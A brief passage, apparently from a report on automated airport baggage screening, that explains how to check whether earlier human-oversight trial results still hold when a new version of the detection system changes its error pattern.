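Researchers could run each new version of the system on the same set of stored bags and compare its errors with those of the old version. If the new version makes slightly fewer errors of the same kind, the earlier results probably still apply. If it rarely errs but misses weapons that people also find hard to see, the earlier results are of little use for predicting how well staff would catch its mistakes. In that case, the researchers should repeat the forced-choice test with the new pattern of errors before the airport relies on the earlier trial.
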